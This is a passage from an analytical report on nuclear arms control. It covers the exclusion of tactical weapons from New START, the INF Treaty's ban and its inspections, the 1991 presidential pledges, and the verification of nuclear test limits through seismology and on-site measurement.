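The 1990s are hard to reconcile with the paradox. Both countries got rid of thousands of tactical weapons after their presidents exchanged pledges in 1991, even though the strategic balance was about as stable as it has ever been. Strategic stability seems to increase the demand for tactical weapons only when the two countries think they might fight. The effect also doesn't require a treaty, since no treaty has ever limited Chinese nuclear forces.

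### Whether smaller warheads are more usable

The treaties sorted weapons by range and launcher, so a tactical weapon can have a larger yield than a strategic one. The Oreshnik is classed as non-strategic, but each of its six warheads may have a yield of 250 kilotons, according to Kristensen and colleagues. The warheads on Russia's submarine-launched strategic missiles have yields of about 100 kilotons.

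The American W76-2 is the reverse case, a low-yield warhead on a strategic missile. The Arms Control Association's *How Appeasing Putin Heightens Nuclear Dangers* (2026) calls it a tactical weapon, presumably because it is meant for limited strikes. New START counted it like any other warhead, so the treaty gave neither side a reason to prefer or avoid small warheads.

Critics of the W76-2 warhead think its low yield makes it more usable, because a smaller explosion kills fewer bystanders and spreads less fallout. Donlevy (2026) makes a similar case against tactical weapons generally in *New Tactical Nuclear Weapons are a Strategic Blunder*. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, argues instead that closer integration of conventional, tactical and strategic forces should make an enemy less willing to use a nuclear weapon.

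But the W76-2 is probably less usable than its yield suggests. It flies on the same Trident missile as much larger warheads, so a Russian officer watching radar could not tell which was coming, and Russia might respond to the launch before it learned the yield. This is less of a problem for a bomb dropped from a fighter, though the fighter has to get through air defences first.

There is no direct evidence on whether being small makes a nuclear weapon usable, since nobody has used one of any size in war since 1945. That record is some evidence that it doesn't, because the two superpowers had many thousands of tactical weapons between them for decades. Since 2022, Russia has fired missiles that can carry nuclear warheads, including the Iskander, in Ukraine, but only with conventional warheads. This doesn't show what Russia would do if it faced a disastrous defeat, but it suggests that leaders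 see a much bigger difference between a conventional weapon and a small nuclear one than between a small nuclear weapon and a large one.

### Attempts to include tactical weapons

American negotiators wanted New START to cover tactical weapons but could not get an agreement, according to DiNanno's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), the text of a speech by the State Department's top arms control official. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Tactical Nuclear Weapons* (2010) is more forgiving, attributing the omission to a lack of time. It also argues that ratifying New START was the best way to reach talks on tactical weapons.

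The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved New START in September 2010 by 14 votes to 4. It attached a declaration that called on the president to begin talks with Russia on tactical weapons as soon as possible, and suggested that the two sides start by telling each other more about the number and location of their warheads. In December the full Senate went further and required the administration to seek negotiations within a year of the treaty taking effect. President Barack Obama had also said he wanted the next round of talks to cover tactical weapons. But the Senate could not bind Russia, which wasn't interested.

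The next attempt came in late 2020, with New START due to expire the following February. The first Trump administration offered a short extension if Russia would freeze all its warheads, including tactical ones, and accept new verification measures. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* records that Russia rejected the offer. In October, Moscow said it could accept a one-year freeze if Washington added no further conditions. This left no agreed way to verify the freeze, and a promise not to build more stored warheads means little if nobody can count the existing ones. President Joe Biden then extended New START for five years without adding limits on tactical weapons.

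New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing its main limits for another year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Donald Trump at first called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied. The day after the treaty expired, DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the most glaring shortfall of the New START model was that it left out tactical weapons. He called for an agreement that took account of all Russian nuclear weapons and of China's growing arsenal. China's ambassador replied that China would not join disarmament talks at this stage.

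DiNanno also said that New START had covered almost all of America's deployed nuclear forces but only a fraction of Russia's stockpile. The comparison is a little unfair, because it counts only deployed weapons for America but the whole stockpile for Russia. Each country has around 1,770 deployed warheads, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates the American stockpile at about 3,700 warheads, and the Russian one is about 4,400. Deployed warheads therefore make up about 48 per cent of the American stockpile and 40 per cent of the Russian, so New START left more than half of each unlimited. The American warheads it left out were mostly strategic ones in storage, while the Russian ones were mostly tactical.

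In June, a Russian Foreign Ministry envoy named Belousov responded that Russian tactical weapons were no threat to the United States and that trying to centre arms control talks on them was futile for now. He also demanded that American nuclear weapons be removed from Europe and the facilities for them dismantled, according to Sputnik Србија's *Москва* (2026), a Serbian-language report from Russian state media. This demand resembles the Soviet complaint about forward-based systems in 1969.

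In November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date for it and announced no arms control negotiations (*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, The Korea Times, 2026).

### Why the imbalance blocks a trade

Russia has about ten times as many tactical nuclear weapons as the United States, according to Exchange Monitor. Russia has 1,794, which implies that the United States has a little under 200. The American weapons are all B61 bombs if the W76-2 counts as strategic.

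An equal limit of 200 tactical warheads would require Russia to give up almost 1,600 and the United States none. If both countries cut their tactical weapons by half, Russia would still have about 900 and the United States about 90, so the disparity that American officials object to would remain. Washington also has no similar weapons to trade for many of the Russian ones, which include torpedoes, depth bombs and air defence missiles.

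A single limit on warheads of every kind would make a fairer bargain. Under a limit of 3,500, Russia would have to cut about 900 warheads and the United States about 200, and each could decide which ones to keep. The United States would also be bargaining with something valuable, its reserve of more than 1,700 strategic warheads, compared with Russia's 810 or so. It could realistically add 400 to 500 of them to its submarines within months, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and load hundreds more onto bombers within days or weeks. Russia has as much reason to worry about that reserve as the United States has to worry about Russia's tactical weapons.

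This sort of limit would require inspectors inside the depots, and the Federation of American Scientists finds it implausible that either country would now let the other's inspectors in at all. One of its analysts has co-written a proposal for a treaty that satellites could verify with some cooperation from the countries they watch. But such a treaty could count only missile launchers and heavy bombers, so it would bring back the limits of the 1970s and again leave out tactical nuclear weapons.

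The other problem is that Russia holds its tactical weapons mainly to make up for NATO's conventional strength, rather than to match American ones, so cuts to the American warheads in storage would not be enough in return. A fair exchange might have to include limits on NATO's conventional forces or missile defences, or on British and French nuclear weapons. When Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in 2023, he said that future talks would have to involve Britain and France. American allies would have a say in most of these concessions, as they did in 1969.

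The imbalance explains the failures since 2010 much better than it explains the original gap. In the 1970s and 1980s the United States had thousands of tactical weapons, and the strategic treaties still left them out. The obstacles were the dispute over forward-based systems, the difficulty of counting the weapons, and NATO's wish to keep its battlefield weapons. The United States then gave up most of what it could have traded when it cut its tactical arsenal in the 1990s.

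Washington may now be rebuilding some of that leverage. A Senate committee has voted to authorise two new theatre-range nuclear weapons, in addition to a sea-launched cruise missile that the Navy could have by the end of the decade. Donlevy thinks the government should abandon them because they make nuclear war more likely. They could give Russia a reason to negotiate, as new American missiles in Europe did in the 1980s, but they could also leave both countries with tactical weapons that neither wants to give up.

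## The INF Treaty and the 1991 pledges: two attempts to cover shorter-range nuclear weapons

In 1979, NATO was worried about the SS-20, a new Soviet missile on a mobile launcher that could hit any capital in Western Europe. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes NATO's response that year as a "dual-track" decision to accept new American missiles in Europe and support talks to limit missiles of this kind. The American missiles gave Moscow a reason to negotiate in the 1980s, and the talks led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987. Four years later, Washington and Moscow promised, without any treaty, to give up most of their battlefield nuclear weapons. The treaty and the promises are evidence that arms control can cover smaller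 nuclear weapons.

### What the INF Treaty banned

The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear and conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each country had three years to destroy its missiles and their launchers, support structures and equipment, according to the US State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*. The Soviet Union destroyed 889 intermediate-range missiles (over 1,000 kilometres) and 957 shorter-range ones, while the United States destroyed 677 and 169, according to the National Security Archive (2019). Together they destroyed 2,692. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* calls the treaty the first agreement to reduce nuclear arms rather than set ceilings on them.

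The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, so unequal arsenals don't always prevent a deal. It helped that both countries ended up with none of the banned missiles. Soviet leaders also badly wanted to get rid of the American missiles, which could reach Soviet territory within minutes. The National Security Archive says the Soviet military supported the treaty for this reason, although many officers opposed including the shorter-range weapons.

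The treaty did not require either country to destroy warheads. Each could remove the nuclear device before crushing or burning the missile, and the United States rebuilt warheads from its Pershing II missiles as B61-10 tactical bombs.

### Why a ban is easier to check than a cap

At Reykjavik in October 1986, the two leaders nearly settled for a cap that would have let each country keep 100 intermediate-range warheads outside Europe. In 1987 Gorbachev agreed to eliminate missiles in both range bands worldwide, an outcome termed "double global zero" in a negotiating history declassified by the CIA.

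This made cheating much easier to detect. Suppose a treaty allows 100 mobile missiles and a country has 120. A satellite pass that spots 60 per cent of them will find about 72, which is within the limit. To prove a violation, analysts would have to find 101 different missiles at the same time, which they would practically never do at that detection rate.

Now suppose the treaty allows none, so one clear photograph would prove a violation. If the country hides 20 so well that a satellite pass has only a 5 per cent chance of finding each one, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent, assuming the chances are independent.

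A ban also removes the legal activity that could hide illegal missiles. Under a cap, a country still has factories, crews in training and regular test flights. NTI, an American non-profit, notes that the INF Treaty banned production and flight tests as well as the missiles. The treaty text published by the Reagan Library (1987) defines support facilities to include factories, repair shops, training sites, storage depots and test ranges. A country could still hide a few old missiles, but it would have trouble keeping them reliable without testing them.

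The verification system was the most intrusive the superpowers had accepted. Inspectors checked what each country had initially declared, watched the missiles being destroyed, and confirmed that bases had closed. They could also visit declared sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first. The history of the On-Site Inspection Agency, the American body set up to do this work, describes such inspections as a new element in US-Soviet arms control.

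The fifth type of inspection, continuous monitoring at factory gates, dealt with the main weakness of the ban. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had made the SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a legal intercontinental missile with a very similar first stage. American inspectors therefore lived beside the plant and checked any departing vehicle large enough to carry an SS-20. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. At former SS-20 bases that now housed SS-25s, inspectors could tell the two missiles apart by measuring the neutrons coming from a closed canister, because an SS-20 had three warheads and an SS-25 had one.

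These inspections ended in 2001, ten years after the last missiles were destroyed.

### The SS-23 and other missiles near 500 kilometres

The Soviet SS-23, or Oka, was a mobile missile that crews could fire in under 30 minutes, compared with about 90 for the older Scud. FAS's *SS-23 SPIDER* gives its range as 400 kilometres. According to NTI, the Soviets said that it had never been tested to 500 kilometres and that the treaty covered it only because the Americans insisted. American officials said it could fly further than 500 kilometres. *Five Years without the INF Treaty* (2024), an article in *Russia in Global Affairs*, supports the lower figure but adds that upgrades could have increased the range.

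The treaty generally defined a ballistic missile's range as the longest distance to which a country had tested it. The SS-23 might well have escaped the treaty under that rule, and later modifications could have taken it past 500 kilometres. The negotiators avoided the problem by naming the missile in the treaty, and the Soviet Union destroyed all 239 that it declared. But it had also supplied some to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, which were not parties to the treaty, and the United States learned of these only in 1990.

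NATO soon planned to replace Lance, a short-range battlefield missile, with one that could fly about 450 kilometres, just below the treaty's 500-kilometre limit. Soviet critics thought this was unfair because the treaty had just eliminated their SS-23, which they said could fly 400 kilometres. *Five Years without the INF Treaty* quotes the Western reply that the SS-23 had a range of more than 500 kilometres and that the talks had not dealt with a replacement for Lance. President George H. W. Bush cancelled the new missile in 1990. Russia later built the Iskander to replace the SS-23 and gave it a declared range of just under 500 kilometres.

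The treaty also exempted missiles launched from ships, submarines and aircraft, whatever their range. The United States destroyed 443 ground-launched Tomahawk cruise missiles but kept the naval version. In 2015 Russian warships in the Caspian Sea fired cruise missiles at targets in Syria about 1,500 kilometres away. The treaty would have prohibited launching them from trucks on the shore. Despite this gap, the ban was useful because ships are expensive and needed for other missions, while trucks are cheap and can be hidden in forests close to the border.

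### The 9M729 and the end of the treaty

Negotiators could name the SS-23 in the treaty because it already existed. The 9M729, a Russian ground-launched cruise missile, came decades later, so whether it was legal depended on its range. The State Department accused Russia of violating the treaty in every annual compliance report from 2014 to 2018.

American intelligence officials said Russia had first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Each test could therefore look legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

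Russia denied this. In January 2019 it put the missile's canister on display and said the range was 480 kilometres. Nobody could check that by looking at the canister, because a cruise missile's range depends on its engine and how much fuel it carries. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine since August and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres, which would make the Russian figure false.

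Russia made its own complaint about the Mk 41 launchers at American missile defence sites in Europe. These were land-based versions of a naval launcher that fires Tomahawks. Washington said the land-based versions could not fire them.

In late 2018, Sokov and Potter thought mutual accusations were increasingly likely to bring the treaty down (*The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, 2018). The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019. Its defence secretary, Mark Esper, accused Russia of a "material breach", according to the US Department of War. American officials were also unhappy that China had never been a party, since most of its ground-launched missiles were in the banned range. Sixteen days after withdrawing, the United States tested a Tomahawk from a Mk 41 launcher on land. The test made the Russian complaint look more reasonable, though it did not prove that the European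 sites could have launched Tomahawks.

The ban had therefore worked well against the missiles that existed in 1987 but poorly against one developed later. Inspections might have helped if they had continued past 2001, but they covered declared sites and could not have measured the range of a missile that Russia said was legal.

### Missile deployments since 2019

After the treaty ended, Vladimir Putin said Russia would not deploy missiles of this range unless the United States did. NATO dismissed the offer because it believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In August 2025 the Russian Foreign Ministry said Russia no longer considered itself bound by this moratorium.

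Russia had already fired its Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. Lewis (2025), in *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, estimates that the missile probably has a range of about 3,500 kilometres with several warheads, and identifies a likely base at a former airfield five kilometres from the Russian border. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat*, reports that Ukraine's intelligence chief said in September 2026 that units of a brigade equipped with the missile were in Belarus.

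The Oreshnik's history also shows a gap at the top of the treaty's range. The US government says that Russia developed it from the RS-26, which flew a little over 2,000 kilometres in tests with a full payload. But Russia had also tested the RS-26 to about 5,800 kilometres, apparently with a lighter payload, which made it an intercontinental missile under the treaty's general rule. The INF Treaty therefore didn't apply to the RS-26, although the missile seemed well suited to hitting targets in Europe.

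The main American system is Typhon, a ground launcher that fires the Navy's Tomahawk and SM-6 missiles. The treaty had exempted naval missiles, so the Army could use existing ones instead of waiting for a new one. Typhon has a range of about 1,000 miles (1,600 kilometres), compared with roughly 186 miles for the other launcher in its battalion (Slayton, 2026, *The Army's main long-range missile battery in Europe fires new weapon*). The battalion was supposed to deploy to Europe in 2026, but the Army cancelled the move in May. The battalion fired its first Tomahawk in California in September.

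Germany had been counting on these missiles to fill in until Europe could build its own. Its defence minister said the change of plan reopened a gap in what German forces could do (Höller, 2026, *German defense minister laments long-range strike ‘gap’ caused by planned US drawdown*). Six European countries are working together on long-range weapons, and Britain and Germany are developing one with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres. In Asia, the United States plans to send more missile launchers to the Philippines (Gomez, 2026, *US to send more missile launchers to the Philippines despite China’s alarm*).

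Even a brief visit by a launcher can now cause a diplomatic row. In September 2026 the Russian Foreign Ministry said that an American launcher in Norway had reduced the prospects for talks on strategic weapons to zero, according to Reuters' *Russia slams US dispatch of missile system to Norway as another blow* (2026). The Norwegian military said the launcher was in the country for a couple of hours during an exercise, according to NTB's *Russland kritiserer utplassering av amerikansk missilsystem i Trøndelag*. The launcher, a Mk 70, fits inside a shipping container. A new ban would have to deal with launchers that look like ordinary freight, which is a harder problem than the SS-20 posed.

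### The 1991 pledges

The INF Treaty did not cover nuclear artillery, naval weapons or missiles with ranges under 500 kilometres. NATO agreed in 1989 to hold talks on the short-range missiles later, but these had not begun by August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev. The Soviet Union began to break up with thousands of tactical warheads spread across its republics.

On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would give up whole categories of tactical weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. Gorbachev replied with similar promises eight days later. Boris Yeltsin, president of the new Russian state, confirmed and extended them in January 1992. These pledges are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

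| Tactical weapons | Bush | Gorbachev | Yeltsin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and short-range ground-launched missiles | Withdraw and destroy all warheads | Destroy all warheads, and nuclear mines | Confirmed; production had stopped |
| Weapons on ships and attack submarines | Remove all; destroy many and store the rest | Remove all; destroy some | Destroy a third |
| Air defence warheads | No pledge | Move to central storage; destroy some | Destroy half |
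| Bombs and missiles for aircraft | Keep those for NATO in Europe | Store them if the United States did too | Destroy half |

Bush chose pledges mainly because they were quick. START I, the first treaty to cut strategic weapons, had taken nine years to negotiate, and the Soviet Union might collapse within months. A treaty on tactical warheads would also have required a way to count them and Senate approval. Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992* notes that the only American proposals that required reciprocity were for talks and for a formal agreement, which became START II. Even close allies heard about the plan only hours before the announcement, too late for detailed consultation.

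Because the 1991 pledges were not negotiated, the two governments didn't have to agree on a fair ratio between unequal arsenals, and each could keep the weapons it still wanted. Bush kept the bombs in Europe and gave up about 1,300 artillery shells and 850 Lance warheads that had lost most of their purpose. Fired from West Germany, many of them could have reached only East Germany, Poland or Czechoslovakia, which were no longer enemies. NATO would probably have removed some of these weapons anyway, since it had offered in 1990 to withdraw its nuclear artillery from Europe if Moscow did the same.

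The pledges quickly achieved their most urgent aim. By May 1992 the tactical warheads in the other former Soviet republics were back in Russia, and in July Bush announced that the American withdrawals were complete. A common estimate is that the two countries together withdrew about 17,000 tactical weapons from service, most of them Soviet.

### The cost of not verifying them

That total is uncertain because nobody outside the Soviet government knew how many weapons it had. Estimates for 1991 range from about 12,000 to more than 21,000. Russia later said it had reduced its tactical arsenal to a quarter of the Soviet level, which could mean from 3,000 to more than 5,000 warheads.

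The 1991 pledges also included no way to settle disputes. In 2004 an American official said that Russia had not fully kept its promises on ground-launched weapons. The Russian Foreign Ministry replied that the pledges were acts of goodwill, not obligations, which was legally correct.

Many of Russia's estimated 232 warheads for ground-launched tactical missiles are presumably for types like the Iskander, the kind of weapon Russia promised to do without. Russia has also said that it has stationed tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, three decades after removing the Soviet ones. Belarus's foreign minister, Maxim Ryzhenkov, told the Indian channel CNN-News18 in November 2026 that this was a forced response to European militarisation. The nuclear cruise missile the United States is developing would return tactical weapons to Navy vessels, so it too may go back on part of its pledge, and like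 Russia it would not be breaking a treaty.

Bush was probably still right not to wait for verification. Inspectors would have given later negotiators a reliable starting figure and some practice in counting stored warheads. But if Moscow had refused to let them into its depots, or argued about it for a year, the warheads might have stayed in republics that were becoming independent countries.

The pledges covered far more weapons than the INF Treaty, but the treaty gave each side much better evidence that the other was complying. Both began to fail when Russia wanted the weapons again. Verification allowed the two countries to destroy the missiles they had in 1987 with confidence, but it did not prevent later demand for new ones. The treaty's inspectors also never had to count warheads in a storage depot, which is the hardest kind of inspection.

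## Nuclear test limits, from 150 kilotons to zero

Instruments thousands of kilometres away can record the ground shaking from a nuclear explosion, whereas outsiders have nothing to measure when a warhead sits in a depot. Between 1963 and 1996, governments negotiated three treaties that progressively tightened limits on nuclear testing until the permitted yield was zero. If lowering a threshold can ever close a gap completely, it should have done so for nuclear testing.

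### From the open air to 150 kilotons

Countries have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, over half of them American, according to Kimball's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Many early tests were in the open air. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) credits protests over the tests' effects on health and the environment with bringing about the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

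President John F. Kennedy also wanted to ban underground tests, but that proved impossible to negotiate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. An underground test can look like an earthquake on a seismometer, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. The Americans lowered their demand to seven visits a year, but the Soviets would not accept more than three.

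Tests of any size therefore remained legal underground, and the superpowers moved their testing there. Radioactive dust occasionally escaped, as in a 10-kiloton American test called Baneberry in 1970. France and China did not sign, and both went on testing in the open air for years. The treaty still greatly reduced fallout, but it did much less to slow the development of new weapons.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country ratified it at first, but both said they would observe it from 1976. The Soviet Union stopped its largest tests, some of which had reached several megatons (millions of tons of TNT).

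Weapon designers could still test a great deal under the cap. Most modern warheads have two stages, a fission bomb called the primary and a larger second stage that the primary sets off. Designers could test the primary at full yield and the second stage at reduced yield. They could also test most tactical weapons at full yield, along with strategic warheads like the 100-kiloton one on American submarines.

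### How a legal test could look like cheating

Seismologists estimate the yield of an underground explosion from its magnitude, which rises with the logarithm of the yield:

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀(*Y*)

Here *m* is the magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons. The constant *a* is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion at a given site, and *b* is how much the magnitude rises when the yield increases tenfold. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, cite values of *a* = 3.92 and *b* = 0.81 for the Nevada test site, and *a* = 4.45 and *b* = 0.75 for Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site, in what is now Kazakhstan.

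Suppose the Soviet Union tests a bomb of exactly 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk. The logarithm of 150 is about 2.176, so the magnitude is 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176, or 6.08. An American analyst who applies the Nevada constants to that reading gets

log₁₀(*Y*) = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 ≈ 2.67

which is a yield of about 465 kilotons. The test is legal but looks three times too large.

The error comes from the rock under Nevada, which is hot and geologically active. It absorbs much of the energy of P waves, the compression waves analysts normally use. The rock under Semipalatinsk is more stable, so the same explosion there produces stronger P waves at a distance.

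Studies inside the US Defense Department had shown this by the early 1970s. Evernden and Marsh (1987) recount in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* that the government rejected the finding until 1977, then adopted a correction of 0.2 magnitude units, although the evidence already pointed to at least 0.4. Applying different corrections to the 150-kiloton example shows how much the size of the correction mattered.

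| Correction subtracted from the magnitude | Apparent yield |
|---|---|
| None | 465 kilotons |
| 0.2 (US government, 1977) | 265 kilotons |
| 0.4 | 150 kilotons |

According to Evernden and Marsh, the Reagan administration based its accusations of Soviet cheating on the correction that was too small. They checked the size of the error using Rayleigh waves, which travel along the earth's surface and lose little extra energy under Nevada. For 33 Soviet tests, yields estimated from P waves with the Nevada constants were three to four times as large as those estimated from Rayleigh waves. A correction of 0.45 made the two estimates agree for Semipalatinsk.

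Even then, the five largest tests since 1978 had an estimated average yield of about 175 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh did not think this proved cheating, because slightly different rock or a slightly larger correction could explain it. An extra 0.05 magnitude units would bring the average down to 150 kilotons. Seismologists could rule out a 450-kiloton test, but they couldn't reliably tell 150 kilotons from 175.

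### Measuring at the test site

The dispute stalled the treaty in the US Senate, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* In 1988 the two governments tried a more direct method, the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each let the other's scientists measure one explosion at its test site. The Americans put a cable down a hole close to the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and the scientists calculated the yield from how fast it shortened. This method doesn't depend on how well seismic waves travel through the earth's mantle.

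The Soviet explosion, on 14 September 1988, also let seismologists compare a Semipalatinsk magnitude with a yield measured on site by cable. A later seismic estimate put the yield at about 112 kilotons. The US government had already begun to accept a larger correction by 1987, so the experiment mostly confirmed what seismologists had been saying for over a decade, but the cable gave senators who distrusted the seismologists' corrections a measurement they could trust.

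In 1990 the two countries added a protocol that allowed measurements like this for any test planned to exceed 50 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaty, and it came into force on 11 December 1990. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test seven weeks earlier.

### How small a test the network can detect

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 banned nuclear explosions altogether and set up a monitoring network run by an organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO. *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026) reports that 307 of the network's 337 planned facilities were working by February 2026. The network uses seismometers and sensors that pick up sound in the oceans, low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive material. It can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, a three-hundredth of the 1974 limit, and it detected all six of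 North Korea's declared tests.

Analysts can detect smaller explosions by spreading many seismometers over a few kilometres and adding up their recordings. The signal adds up fully while random noise partly cancels, so 25 instruments improve the ratio of signal to noise about fivefold. This lowers the detection threshold by 0.7 magnitude units, which, with the Semipalatinsk constants, means analysts can detect an explosion about a ninth as large. By 1989 an array in Norway could probably detect a 100-ton explosion at Semipalatinsk.

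Analysts can also search new data for patterns that match records of earlier explosions at the same place. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2020 report that this method may reveal underground tests of a few tons or less at known test sites.

In the early 1990s, some experts feared that industrial blasting would mask small nuclear tests. Each year, industry sets off hundreds of chemical explosions larger than a kiloton and thousands between 100 tons and a kiloton. But miners usually fire the charges in sequence, not all at once. Khalturin and colleagues found that this and other blasting practices typically reduce the seismic magnitude by 1.5 to 2 units, so seismometers detect only about a hundredth of the blasts the experts had expected.

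A country can try to hide a test by "decoupling", or setting off the bomb in a large underground chamber so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. The biggest reduction on record is a factor of 70, in a salt dome. Liang cites an estimate of 20 to 40 for harder rock. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American warheads, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel in September 2026 to improve its methods for detecting decoupled tests (NNSA, 2026).

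### What counts as zero

The 1996 treaty bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but doesn't define an explosion. President Bill Clinton had proposed a "zero yield" standard in August 1995, and the Arms Control Association says the negotiating record supports reading the treaty that way. Kimball, the association's head and a longtime supporter of the treaty, points out that China's negotiator said in March 1996 that the ban would apply "without any threshold". He says the other four main nuclear powers made similar statements.

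Under the accepted reading, a zero-yield limit allows some fission but bans a self-sustaining chain reaction. Let *k* be the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If *k* is 0.9, 1,000 initial fissions lead to about 10,000 in total and the reaction dies out. If *k* stays at 1.1, the number of fissions in each generation grows nearly 14,000-fold after 100 generations, which takes about a millionth of a second in a bomb. So there is still a threshold, at *k* = 1, but no distant seismometer can measure it.

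Subcritical experiments, which stay below this line, remain legal. The United States held 28 of them in Nevada between 1997 and 2014 to see how plutonium behaves when explosives compress it, and Russia has reportedly held some too (Congressional Research Service). Hydronuclear tests are just above the line. They start a self-sustaining reaction but release very little energy. The treaty bans them, though from outside they look just like subcritical experiments.

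The State Department has accused Russia of conducting experiments that "created nuclear yield" and were inconsistent with the American "zero-yield" standard, according to a finding quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. That wording leaves open whether Russia is breaking a rule it accepts or interprets the rule differently. Russia denies the accusation, and the evidence is secret.

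Tiny tests are of limited use to a country as experienced as Russia or the United States. Kimball cites a 2002 review by the US National Academy of Sciences, which suggests that explosions under 10 tons add little or nothing to the design of new warheads. A later academy report, which Liang summarises, found that tests of up to 100 tons could help a country check safety and develop simple low-yield fission weapons. With tests between 100 tons and a kiloton, it could also try out better designs and compact warheads. The tests that are easiest to hide are therefore most useful for developing small weapons.

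### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

On 30 October 2025, President Donald Trump said he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The order confused many people. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Energy Department is responsible for testing warheads, and some people thought Trump meant missile tests. In February 2026, DiNanno said Trump had meant secret Russian and Chinese nuclear tests.

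DiNanno also said that China had carried out a test on 22 June 2020, used decoupling to hide it, and prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. His colleague Christopher Yeaw added that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur, China's former test site, and that the signal did not fit an earthquake or mining. China called the accusation groundless and an excuse for the United States to resume testing.

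With the Semipalatinsk constants, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tons. If decoupling had reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, the real yield would have been roughly 100 to 200 tons. These estimates are rough because the constants come from much larger explosions at another site. They suggest that the American account is physically possible, but a small earthquake could have the same magnitude.

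Independent seismologists have not settled the matter. Floyd reported two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart, and said they were far too small for the network's data to show what caused them. The Norwegian foundation NORSAR found strong compression waves, as an explosion would produce, but warned that an earthquake can look similar when the data come from only one good station. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the claim.

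JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) records that eleven days before describing those events, Floyd had said the network detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion. A Chinese ambassador used the earlier statement to rebut the accusation (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). But the network can identify tests only above about 500 tonnes, so the statement doesn't rule out a 100-ton test.

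The treaty provides for on-site inspections in cases like this, but only once it is in force. First, 44 named countries must ratify it, and nine have not (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, *Nuclear Testing*, 2026). China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have only signed it, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Tonga's ratification in July 2026 brought the total to 179 (CTBTO, *Press Releases*), but Tonga isn't one of the 44. In November about 250 experts were practising inspections in Namibia, according to the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* (2026), but for now they have no right to inspect Lop Nur.

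The main nuclear powers could agree on checks without waiting for the treaty. Kimball suggests putting neutron detectors at the sites of subcritical experiments, to show that no self-sustaining chain reaction occurred, and more seismometers near the old test sites. In May 2026 the United States, Britain and France called for measures to detect tests "of any yield". CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials have discussed visiting each other's nuclear facilities, an idea China raised first. The Chinese news site Guancha (2026) adds that they discussed test sites, though the talks are informal. The obstacle, as Coe and Vaynman describe, is that inspectors close enough to see a tiny test may also learn a good deal about the host's weapons.

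The United States could also resume testing. Kimball says that an internal NNSA document contains a plan to carry out Trump's order before the end of 2028, and that a simple test would take 6 to 10 months to prepare. The heads of the NNSA and US Strategic Command have said there is no technical need to test, and Kimball expects opposition at home and abroad to limit what the administration can do.

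### Detection or political will

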